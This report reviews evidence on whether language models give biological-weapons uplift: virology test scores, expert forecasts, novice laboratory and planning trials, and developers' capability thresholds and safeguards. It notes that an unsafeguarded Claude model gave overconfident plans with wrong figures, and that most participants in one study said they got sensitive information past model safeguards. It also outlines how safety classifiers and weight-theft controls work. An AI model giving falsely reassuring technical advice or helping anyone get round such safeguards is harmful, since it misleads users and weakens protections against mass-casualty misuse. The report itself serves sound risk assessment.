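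The figure of 94 per cent is the share of experts whom o3 beat, all but two of the 36, though it is also easy to misread as o3's score. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, an evaluation of 27 models, found that o3 did about twice as well as the virologists on the questions without images. If the experts' average on those questions was also near 22 per cent, o3 got more than half of them wrong.

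Comparisons with individual experts are rough because SecureBio often gives an expert only some of the questions, so luck affects a human score more than a model's. On another of its tests, only one expert beat GPT-5.5, and that person had answered just two questions. The result for o3 is good evidence that it knew more of the relevant virology than a typical virologist did, but weaker evidence about how it compared with the best virologists.

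Later models have passed those too. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent in April 2026, higher than every expert tested. Only one model SecureBio had previously assessed, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also beaten every expert. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54 per cent for OpenAI's next flagship. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 55.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59 per cent for Mythos 5 and 55 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

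Differences this small between leading models mean little. When Anthropic used an older version of its testing software, Opus 5 scored 59 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 56, reversing their order. These scores also aren't comparable with all earlier ones. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio on which the average human baseline was 40 per cent, so a model's score of 50 per cent there would be much less impressive.

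Progress on biology tests also seems to have slowed recently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no clear increase in biological capability. The apparent slowdown may be due to the tests as much as the models, since ambiguous or mistaken answer keys limit how high any model can score.

### Other tests of practical knowledge

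OpenAI runs three more tests of laboratory knowledge. In one, the model has to explain how to fix errors that the testers have put into well-known published protocols. Another asks multiple-choice questions that only people in the field, or people who have tried the procedure, are supposed to be able to answer. For the third, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves that are not available online, and invented realistic mistakes in carrying them out. GPT-6 Astra refused some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on its score by counting refusals as correct.

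| Test | Questions | Expert mark to beat | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322, select all true statements | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answers | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
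| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answers | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether the model beat the experts on the tacit knowledge test depends on how its refusals are counted. The scores imply that it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, about 16. That means it got about 86 per cent of the rest right, which is above the experts' score, but the comparison is misleading if the questions it refused were also the ones it would have found hardest.

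TroubleshootingBench is perhaps the best evidence that the models have practical knowledge, because it uses unpublished protocols that they cannot have memorised. SecureBio's specialists noticed something similar when they questioned GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a study that had not yet been published.

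The result on published protocols is harder to explain, because GPT-6 Astra beat the strong experts on unfamiliar protocols but fell short of them on well-known ones. OpenAI's 2025 model card gave the median expert score on this test as 42 per cent, so a model that outscores nearly every virologist on another set of questions is about average on this one. Some of the difference may arise because the human scores came from only 19 experts in one case and 12 in the other, too few to set a precise standard.

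More realistic tests also produce lower scores. In *LABBench2* (2026), a revised set of biology research tasks, models have to write their own answers and sometimes find the relevant papers or files first. Their accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower than on the original version. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that models did fairly well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best.

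Older tests also relied on images that scientists had selected for publication. Partly for that reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. A beginner's photograph of a failed experiment is likely to be much less clear than a published figure.

### What forecasters expected

Even o3's result in 2025 surprised specialists. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of them expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then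 tested virologists for comparison and found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most respondents had expected.

The survey also covered the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years if the yearly risk stayed constant. Assuming AI matched the top team by early 2026, the estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, or about one every 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

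In a separate scenario, the experts were asked to imagine that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular live virus. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept the weights of leading models private and protected the models against attempts to get round their safeguards, and if major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The 1.5 per cent and 0.4 per cent in the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, come from different scenarios, although they appear so close together that a reader could easily think safeguards reduce one to the other.

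A later survey gives reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5 per cent a year because o3 passed the test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people some time after August 2025, when the match had already happened. Their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, the same as the first group's estimate before anyone knew of the match.

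The two groups contained different people in different proportions, so the comparison is imperfect. But the second group did not think that the test result had multiplied the risk by five. One possible explanation is that the first group, who expected a match only in the 2030s, took a match by 2026 as a sign that AI would be advancing very quickly in every respect. They may also have expected a model with a virologist's knowledge to help a novice more than it did.

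### Whether the claim shifted

A sceptic could describe this history as a retreat. On this reading, people first warned that chatbots would give out dangerous information, then decided that the real danger was help with experiments after the RAND and OpenAI studies of early 2024 found no significant gain.

Some early claims fit this description. Soice et al. and Gopal et al. studied what people could learn from a chatbot in a few hours or less, and Chaudhry and Klein warned about access to hazardous information.

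But the two most careful early warnings were already about practical steps. In June 2023 Sandbrink thought that AI assistants might supply "weak" tacit knowledge, and that Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist had, in effect, lacked help with troubleshooting. A month later Amodei told the Senate that future systems might "fill in all the missing pieces", by which he meant knowledge that people could not simply look up. The studies with disappointing results appeared six months later, so neither Sandbrink nor Amodei can have adopted this idea in response to them.

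OpenAI also seems to have taken an early interest in practical knowledge. It wrote its multiple-choice questions on the subject with Gryphon Scientific, presumably before the firm was sold in April 2024, so the work probably began around the time of OpenAI's GPT-4 trial.

The second reading is therefore more accurate for Amodei and Sandbrink, though the first has some merit for the looser claims that reached most of the public. The early studies were too small to reject the information claim, and later ones found that models did help people find and use information, so the first reading is wrong to assume that this claim had failed. The method of testing changed most. Researchers began with written plans, which are easy to collect, and turned to troubleshooting as models improved and the first tests became too easy or too vague.

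Amodei's phrase "missing pieces" of knowledge is open to interpretation. It could mean facts, advice on a failed experiment, or all possible help short of doing the physical work. The Virology Capabilities Test supports his claim under the second meaning, at least for the kinds of problem it contains. He did not say that a chatbot would give a beginner manual skill.

The next version of the claim may be that models can do the laboratory work themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out a laboratory workflow by itself, in simulation, on three harmless organisms. If automated laboratories become cheap and easy to use, a novice's lack of manual skill may stop mattering. But this prediction is a new forecast, which needs its own date and evidence, and it would be unfair to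 use it to defend a 2023 forecast about what chatbots would do for people.

### From a good answer to a successful experiment

A model can do very well on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner, partly because the test questions are written by experts. A virologist describing a failed experiment knows which details to include and what to call them. A beginner may report only that the cells died, leaving out the detail that explains why because it didn't seem important, and the model may then give a good answer to a different problem.

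Some newer evidence supports the sceptics' point about recognising bad advice. When Anthropic had people test a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards, the model tended to produce optimistic plans and assurances that practical obstacles would not be a problem. It readily revised the plans when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten. Testers who knew how to question the model caught more of these errors, while those who didn't carried them into the next stage. Such errors matter more in a laboratory than in a written test, because a single one may waste several weeks. Anthropic thinks the problem may be worse in the version it tested than in the one it released, but an attacker who has removed a model's safeguards would be using something like the tested version.

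A beginner can understand correct advice and still fail. They may learn from a model that they handled the cells too roughly, then do the same the next day. Correcting this takes practice, which advice can make more efficient but can't replace.

All this suggests that the models help trained people more easily than untrained ones. SecureBio's specialists found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, gave "meaningful expert uplift", although they still had to make up for its limited judgement. In an exercise for Anthropic, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell whether a plan came from a team with a plant disease specialist or one with a general microbiologist. No team worked without a model, so the exercise did not measure uplift, but seven of the nine participants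 who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without one. In written planning, the model seems to have supplied most of the plant disease expertise that a general microbiologist lacks. Someone who has never used a pipette lacks much more, and a written plan supplies less of what they need.

Forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the opposite of their error about the virology test. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents what percentage of novices would complete the trial's three core laboratory tasks. The median forecast was 27 per cent for novices with models and 12 per cent for those with only the internet. The actual rates were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40 and 30 per cent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16 and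 8 per cent, though the ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The virologists may have overestimated novices because they do this work every day and have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

Sixty-five of the respondents answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, though 30 kept the same estimate and nine raised theirs. They expected 7 per cent of novices with models to complete the tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. If 25 per cent succeeded with models in a repeat trial and 5 per cent succeeded without them, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent.

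## Trials with novices in 2025 and 2026

The forecasters had some reason to expect more from the models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported that novices using models of the same generation were no more likely than those without them to finish a series of laboratory tasks. Both results can be true, since the first study tested planning and the second tested laboratory work.

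### Planning on paper

In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside companies, and Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

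The internet group averaged 25 per cent. The group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, and a group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, averaged 42 per cent. Anthropic calculated these scores as 2.53 and 1.70 times the internet group's. The ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 on the same updated rubric, so the help seems to have grown as the models improved.

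Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points for both the 25 and the 63 per cent, but did not explain what the margins represent. If they are standard deviations, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the true ratio is probably between 1.7 and 3.7. If they are standard errors, the gap is only borderline statistically significant, though individual scores would have had to vary enormously. Anthropic also did not describe the participants' backgrounds or mention random assignment. The participants presumably had basic technical training, such as a science degree, since the trial was meant to represent people with that training.

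Before the trial, Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk and 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic thought too close to the lower threshold to rule out danger, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. This caution was reasonable, because with so few participants the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. The upper threshold was of no use in this trial, because the internet group scored 25 per cent and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4.

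Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, including all the plans written with Claude Opus 4. A real attacker who followed such a plan would presumably have failed unless they noticed and fixed the mistake, so a score of 63 per cent does not mean a 63 per cent chance of success. Anthropic calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also depend on materials, practical skill and persistence.

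Few other developers were running such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with running one, although OpenAI and Meta had tested earlier models this way.

The study by Zhang and colleagues supports Anthropic's result with a different kind of written task. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems with models as without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the gain was clearly large. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems and could consult several models, mainly from the first half of 2025. But the participants were less varied than the eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a science background did the question-and-answer tests, alternating between working with and without models, while 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did the longer computing tasks. About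 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

### Working in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous answers.

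Participants received safety training but no instruction in biology. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of what to achieve, but had to work out the procedure themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, which represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

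| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample (extension) | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

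None of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells (p = 0.059), where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63 per cent of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the team did not correct for their number, so the result is only suggestive evidence of an effect.

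The models' advantage was more consistent in the intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more people with models than without reached the step, and the exception was the last step of assembling the DNA. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) The steps are not independent, which weakens this evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few able people can put their group ahead throughout the task. A statistical model fitted to each task separately gave a probability of 81 to 96 per cent that language models helped people get further.

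### What the interval excludes

The completion rate for the core sequence was 1.4 percentage points lower with models than with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval, 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher). If about 7 per cent of novices would succeed with the internet alone, this result is hard to reconcile with a success rate above about 14 per cent with models. The interval excludes the 21-point rise, from 19 to 40 per cent, that the team had planned for when deciding how many people to recruit. It also excludes the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected.

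When estimating the risk of an epidemic, Righetti assumed that language models would give science and engineering graduates a 10-point gain. The trial's results also narrowly rule out a gain that large on its own tasks, at least with mid-2025 models and novices like these.

The completion rate among novices with a model was 0.79 times the rate among those without one, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut novices' chances to about a quarter, made no difference, or more than doubled them. The interval includes both the ratio of 2.53 from Anthropic's planning trial and the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters expected. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about this ratio.

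The interval is wide because so few people finished. With five successes in the internet group, 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to complete the sequence for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

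After the trial, the team combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that models help at all at 86 per cent. This analysis uses far more of the data, but the team chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. The trial as a whole seems best read as showing a modest benefit.

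A modest benefit could still matter. Among Righetti's 20 million science and engineering graduates, each additional percentage point would mean 200,000 more people who could do the work. No trial with 153 participants could detect a change that small. But the trial's tasks were easier than the actual work, so its percentages don't apply directly to those graduates.

### What people did with the models

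Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 messages a day. Some hardly used them, while others generated more than a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out an effect of practice. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way for a beginner to ask what has gone wrong.

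Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Those without models became more convinced that one would have helped, but they were overestimating how useful the models were.

Results fell furthest short of expectations in assembling DNA. The team had planned the trial assuming that models would raise the success rate at this task from about 59 to 86 per cent, the largest gain it assumed for any task in the core sequence. The actual rates were 18 per cent without models and 16 per cent with them. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they also had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend the right pieces and materials. They often got these wrong. People with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than the others, but placed correct orders at about the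 same rate.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the usual explanation for the result, that chatbots cannot teach manual skill, is incomplete. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

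In the trial, 14 people with models produced the virus, which they could attempt only after succeeding with the cells, but no more than four of them also assembled the DNA correctly. If better advice had got all 14 through that task, 18 per cent of the group with models would have completed the core sequence, and the difference from the internet group would have been statistically significant. That is an upper limit for those 14 people, since some would surely have failed even with perfect advice, but better advice might also have helped others to produce the virus. Checking whether newer models give better answers to old questions is quick and cheap, but it cannot show what novices would do with those answers.

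### How both results can be true

The results conflict partly because the trials were scored differently. Anthropic gave partial credit for a plan, while the main result of the laboratory trial counted only people who completed all three core tasks. If Anthropic had counted only plans without a critical failure, every group would have scored zero and its trial would have found no difference either. If Hong and colleagues had used progress through the steps as their main measure, they would probably have reported a small benefit. Scored the same way, both trials suggest that models help people get further but don't help many of them finish.

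The benefit still seems larger on paper than in the laboratory, as one would expect, because graders in a planning trial mark text, which is what a language model produces. Participants can hand in much of what the model writes and need only enough judgement to avoid making it worse, though the novices in Zhang's study often did make it worse. In a laboratory, people have to carry out the advice, and a mistake that would lose them a few marks in a plan can ruin a week's work.

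The two trials also covered different parts of the process. Anthropic's participants had to plan how to acquire a weapon, whereas Hong and colleagues gave theirs the equipment, materials and workspace. The laboratory trial therefore left out some of the planning and organising that models may help with most. Its participants also didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project, which would have been harder for both groups. A model could therefore help a lot with planning an attack even if it helps only a little with laboratory work.

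The planning trial partly supports the forecast in Amodei's testimony, at the two-year end of its range. It showed that a model without safeguards could supply many pieces of a plan that people did not find online themselves, but that important gaps remained. The laboratory trial did not find the large increase in practical ability that Amodei warned might follow.

### Motivation, time and practice

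Participants in the laboratory trial received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, which suggests they were reasonably committed. They were not allowed to study the subject between sessions, and the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures. A determined attacker could read every evening and carry on for a year, but would also have to find a laboratory and buy the materials without attracting attention.

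More time would have raised the success rates, but its effect on the gap between the groups is less clear. If models mainly make people faster, a deadline exaggerates their value, because people without them would eventually succeed too. This may be true of growing cells, which half the people with models had done after about 31 days and half of those without after about 45. If models instead get people past early obstacles that would otherwise stop them for good, a deadline understates their value, because some of those people would have finished later. People with models were ahead in the intermediate steps, which is consistent with both possibilities.

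In the small Los Alamos trial, most of the difference between people with and without the model came from a single obstacle, the second day's work. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that nearly everyone completed the first day's work. On the second day, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining people without it, and everyone who got past that day finished. Staff offered help to people who were stuck, including help with writing questions for the model, so the trial did not measure the model's value to someone working alone. Some users complained that reading the model's long answers slowed the experiment down.

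Practice with AI may matter more than any of this. All 153 people in the larger trial had four hours of general training in using language models, which is more than most of the public has had but not much preparation for two months of laboratory work. Righetti, who helped run the trial, points out in a commentary for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that such a study measures the combined effect of what the model can do and how well people can use it. Many participants may have been slow to learn, and other companies can take months to build useful tools around a new model. The trial may therefore have underestimated what the same models could eventually do for novices. Righetti still thinks it shows that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from the written tests.

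Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of growing the cells successfully. That difference is about as large as the one between participants who had the models and those who didn't.

### Newer models and later trials

The results are already old for this field. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so neither could have made much difference. The Los Alamos study, released in December 2025, tested an even older model, OpenAI's o1.

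Later trials have mostly gone back to testing written work, and some have used experts instead of novices. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, as with the internet alone. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 2026 trial in which biologists with models averaged 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those without. None of the plans was fully workable. These results suggest that models help experts with planning too, but they give little evidence of whether a beginner could carry out a plan.

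There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models released after August 2025. Righetti argues that time is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one widely used set of biology questions, but it took four people more than a year of full-time work. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check whether the quicker written tests can be trusted. That would suit models whose developers can tighten safeguards after release, but not models with public weights.

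## Developers' threshold decisions in 2025 and 2026

Developers judge a new model before release using written tests, small planning trials and experts' opinions, under rules that each company wrote for itself. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added safeguards because a new model might have reached, or was approaching, a level of ability that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. None of the three claimed at the time to have shown that its model had reached that level.

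### How a threshold leads to safeguards

A developer publishes a framework that defines a capability threshold and lists the safeguards it will apply if a model reaches it. The developer tests new models against that threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Before this version, which dates from April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025).

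Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt more explicitly with doubt by requiring the next set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and adds an alert that goes off before a model reaches them, to give the company time to investigate and prepare.

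The table compares the thresholds. Anthropic's wording comes from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's from April 2025, and Google's from the version in force in mid-2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model lets them do | Baseline | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons ("CB-1") | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Maintains ASL-3 protections or better |
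| OpenAI, "High" | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Adds safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with few resources | Cause a mass-casualty event | Not stated | Adds security and limits on misuse |
| Anthropic, novel weapons ("CB-2") | A well-resourced team | Develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Extends protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses |
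| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make one unaided | Not stated | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are nearly the same. Both concern help to someone with some technical education, so a model could reach either one and still be of little use to the completely unskilled attacker described in many news reports.

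OpenAI compares every model with the same 2021 baseline, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem of missing a large total increase in uplift because each model improves only slightly on the last. But the baseline is hard to use in a trial, because researchers can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. Web search now includes AI, so a trial with a control group using today's internet would tend to understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

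OpenAI also bases its decisions about chemical weapons largely on biological evidence. It prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and treats the results as indicators for the whole category of biological and chemical weapons. It might therefore miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry alone.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher thresholds look alike but lead to different actions. OpenAI would stop development until it knew what safeguards it needed. Anthropic would extend its existing kind of protection to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. It recommends stronger protection across the whole industry, enough that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat a model's safeguards or steal its weights, but says it can't commit to this unilaterally.

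### The decisions of 2025

Claude Opus 4 came first, in May 2025. Three months earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections but that its successors might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the preparations that followed. The evidence on Opus 4 included the planning trial, whose result came close to the limit Anthropic had set for acceptable risk. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company also used expert red teaming and tests of virology, general biology and computational work, and was "unable to rule out" the kind of uplift that ASL-3 is meant to guard against.

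In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required these protections, though it had ruled out the need for the next level up. One reason it gave for acting early was that it could find and fix faults in the safeguards before depending on them. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic wanted to prevent anyone from extracting a long series of useful answers, so it did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It paid outside researchers to look for weaknesses and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems.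 Because the weights are so large, copying them would take long enough that Anthropic could notice and cut the connection.

These controls were mainly meant to stop criminals and other groups without state backing. On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic (2026) amended a footnote in its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but its timing invites suspicion because the company had to meet the standard days later.

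OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The company treated it as High, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold even if none looked important alone.

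The test results were mixed. The model did no better than its predecessors on virology troubleshooting. It set a new high on correcting published protocols but remained below the median expert. SecureBio gave it ten hard questions that required thorough reading of the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought its errors could still waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

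Much of this evidence concerned people with more training than the novices described in OpenAI's formal threshold. OpenAI seems to have recognised the mismatch, because it also prepared safeguards against directly helping experts who work with known threats, a danger the threshold did not cover.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers on sensitive biology. It also ran two filters on all the product's traffic. The first detected biological content, and the second, a reasoning model, classified whether that content was dangerous. OpenAI tested the second filter on deliberately difficult examples, including attacks that had got past an earlier version. It caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI reviewed suspicious accounts, banned offenders, and said it might report extreme cases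 to the police.

Some of the staff defended the decision in public. Fortune (2025) reported that one said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures, even though nobody could say for sure that it enabled a novice to do severe harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a "significant step".

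At the start of August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer reasoning, had reached the early warning alert for CBRN uplift. Google presented this as a sign that the model had a good deal of relevant technical knowledge, which called for further evaluation and for precautions in the meantime. It did not say that the model had reached the critical capability level. Days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated the reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, as High, using the same wording as for ChatGPT Agent.

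Developers outside the United States were doing similar work. In July the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assesses models in seven risk areas, including biological and chemical risks. The framework has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

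### Firmer judgements in 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this "a non-trivial decision" and noted that Anthropic was already preparing the next level of safeguards for CBRN risks.

Anthropic then rewrote its policy. The February 2026 version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier policy had promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company also admitted that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The company now puts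 less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

Even so, Anthropic's language about the lower threshold, CB-1, became firmer. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes, describes Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as having "likely crossed" CB-1. Anthropic said that it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July, and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It was most direct about Claude Mythos 5.1, also in September, stating that the model has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". In May 2025 the company had said only that it could not rule this out.

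The judgement did not extend to the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. In June Anthropic thought the model would give limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up those who could.

Anthropic has been less sure about the higher threshold, CB-2. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it judged that neither had crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It held its view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and limited direct access to vetted users.

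Anthropic's uncertainty seems justified. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model. The participants judged it lacking in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. As far as the group knew, Anthropic had not introduced an automated test for CB-2 since May. Exercises with people capture things that a multiple-choice test misses, but they are slow, involve few participants and depend on how well those participants use the model. If a new model suddenly overcame the weaknesses that participants had found, a small exercise could easily understate the change.

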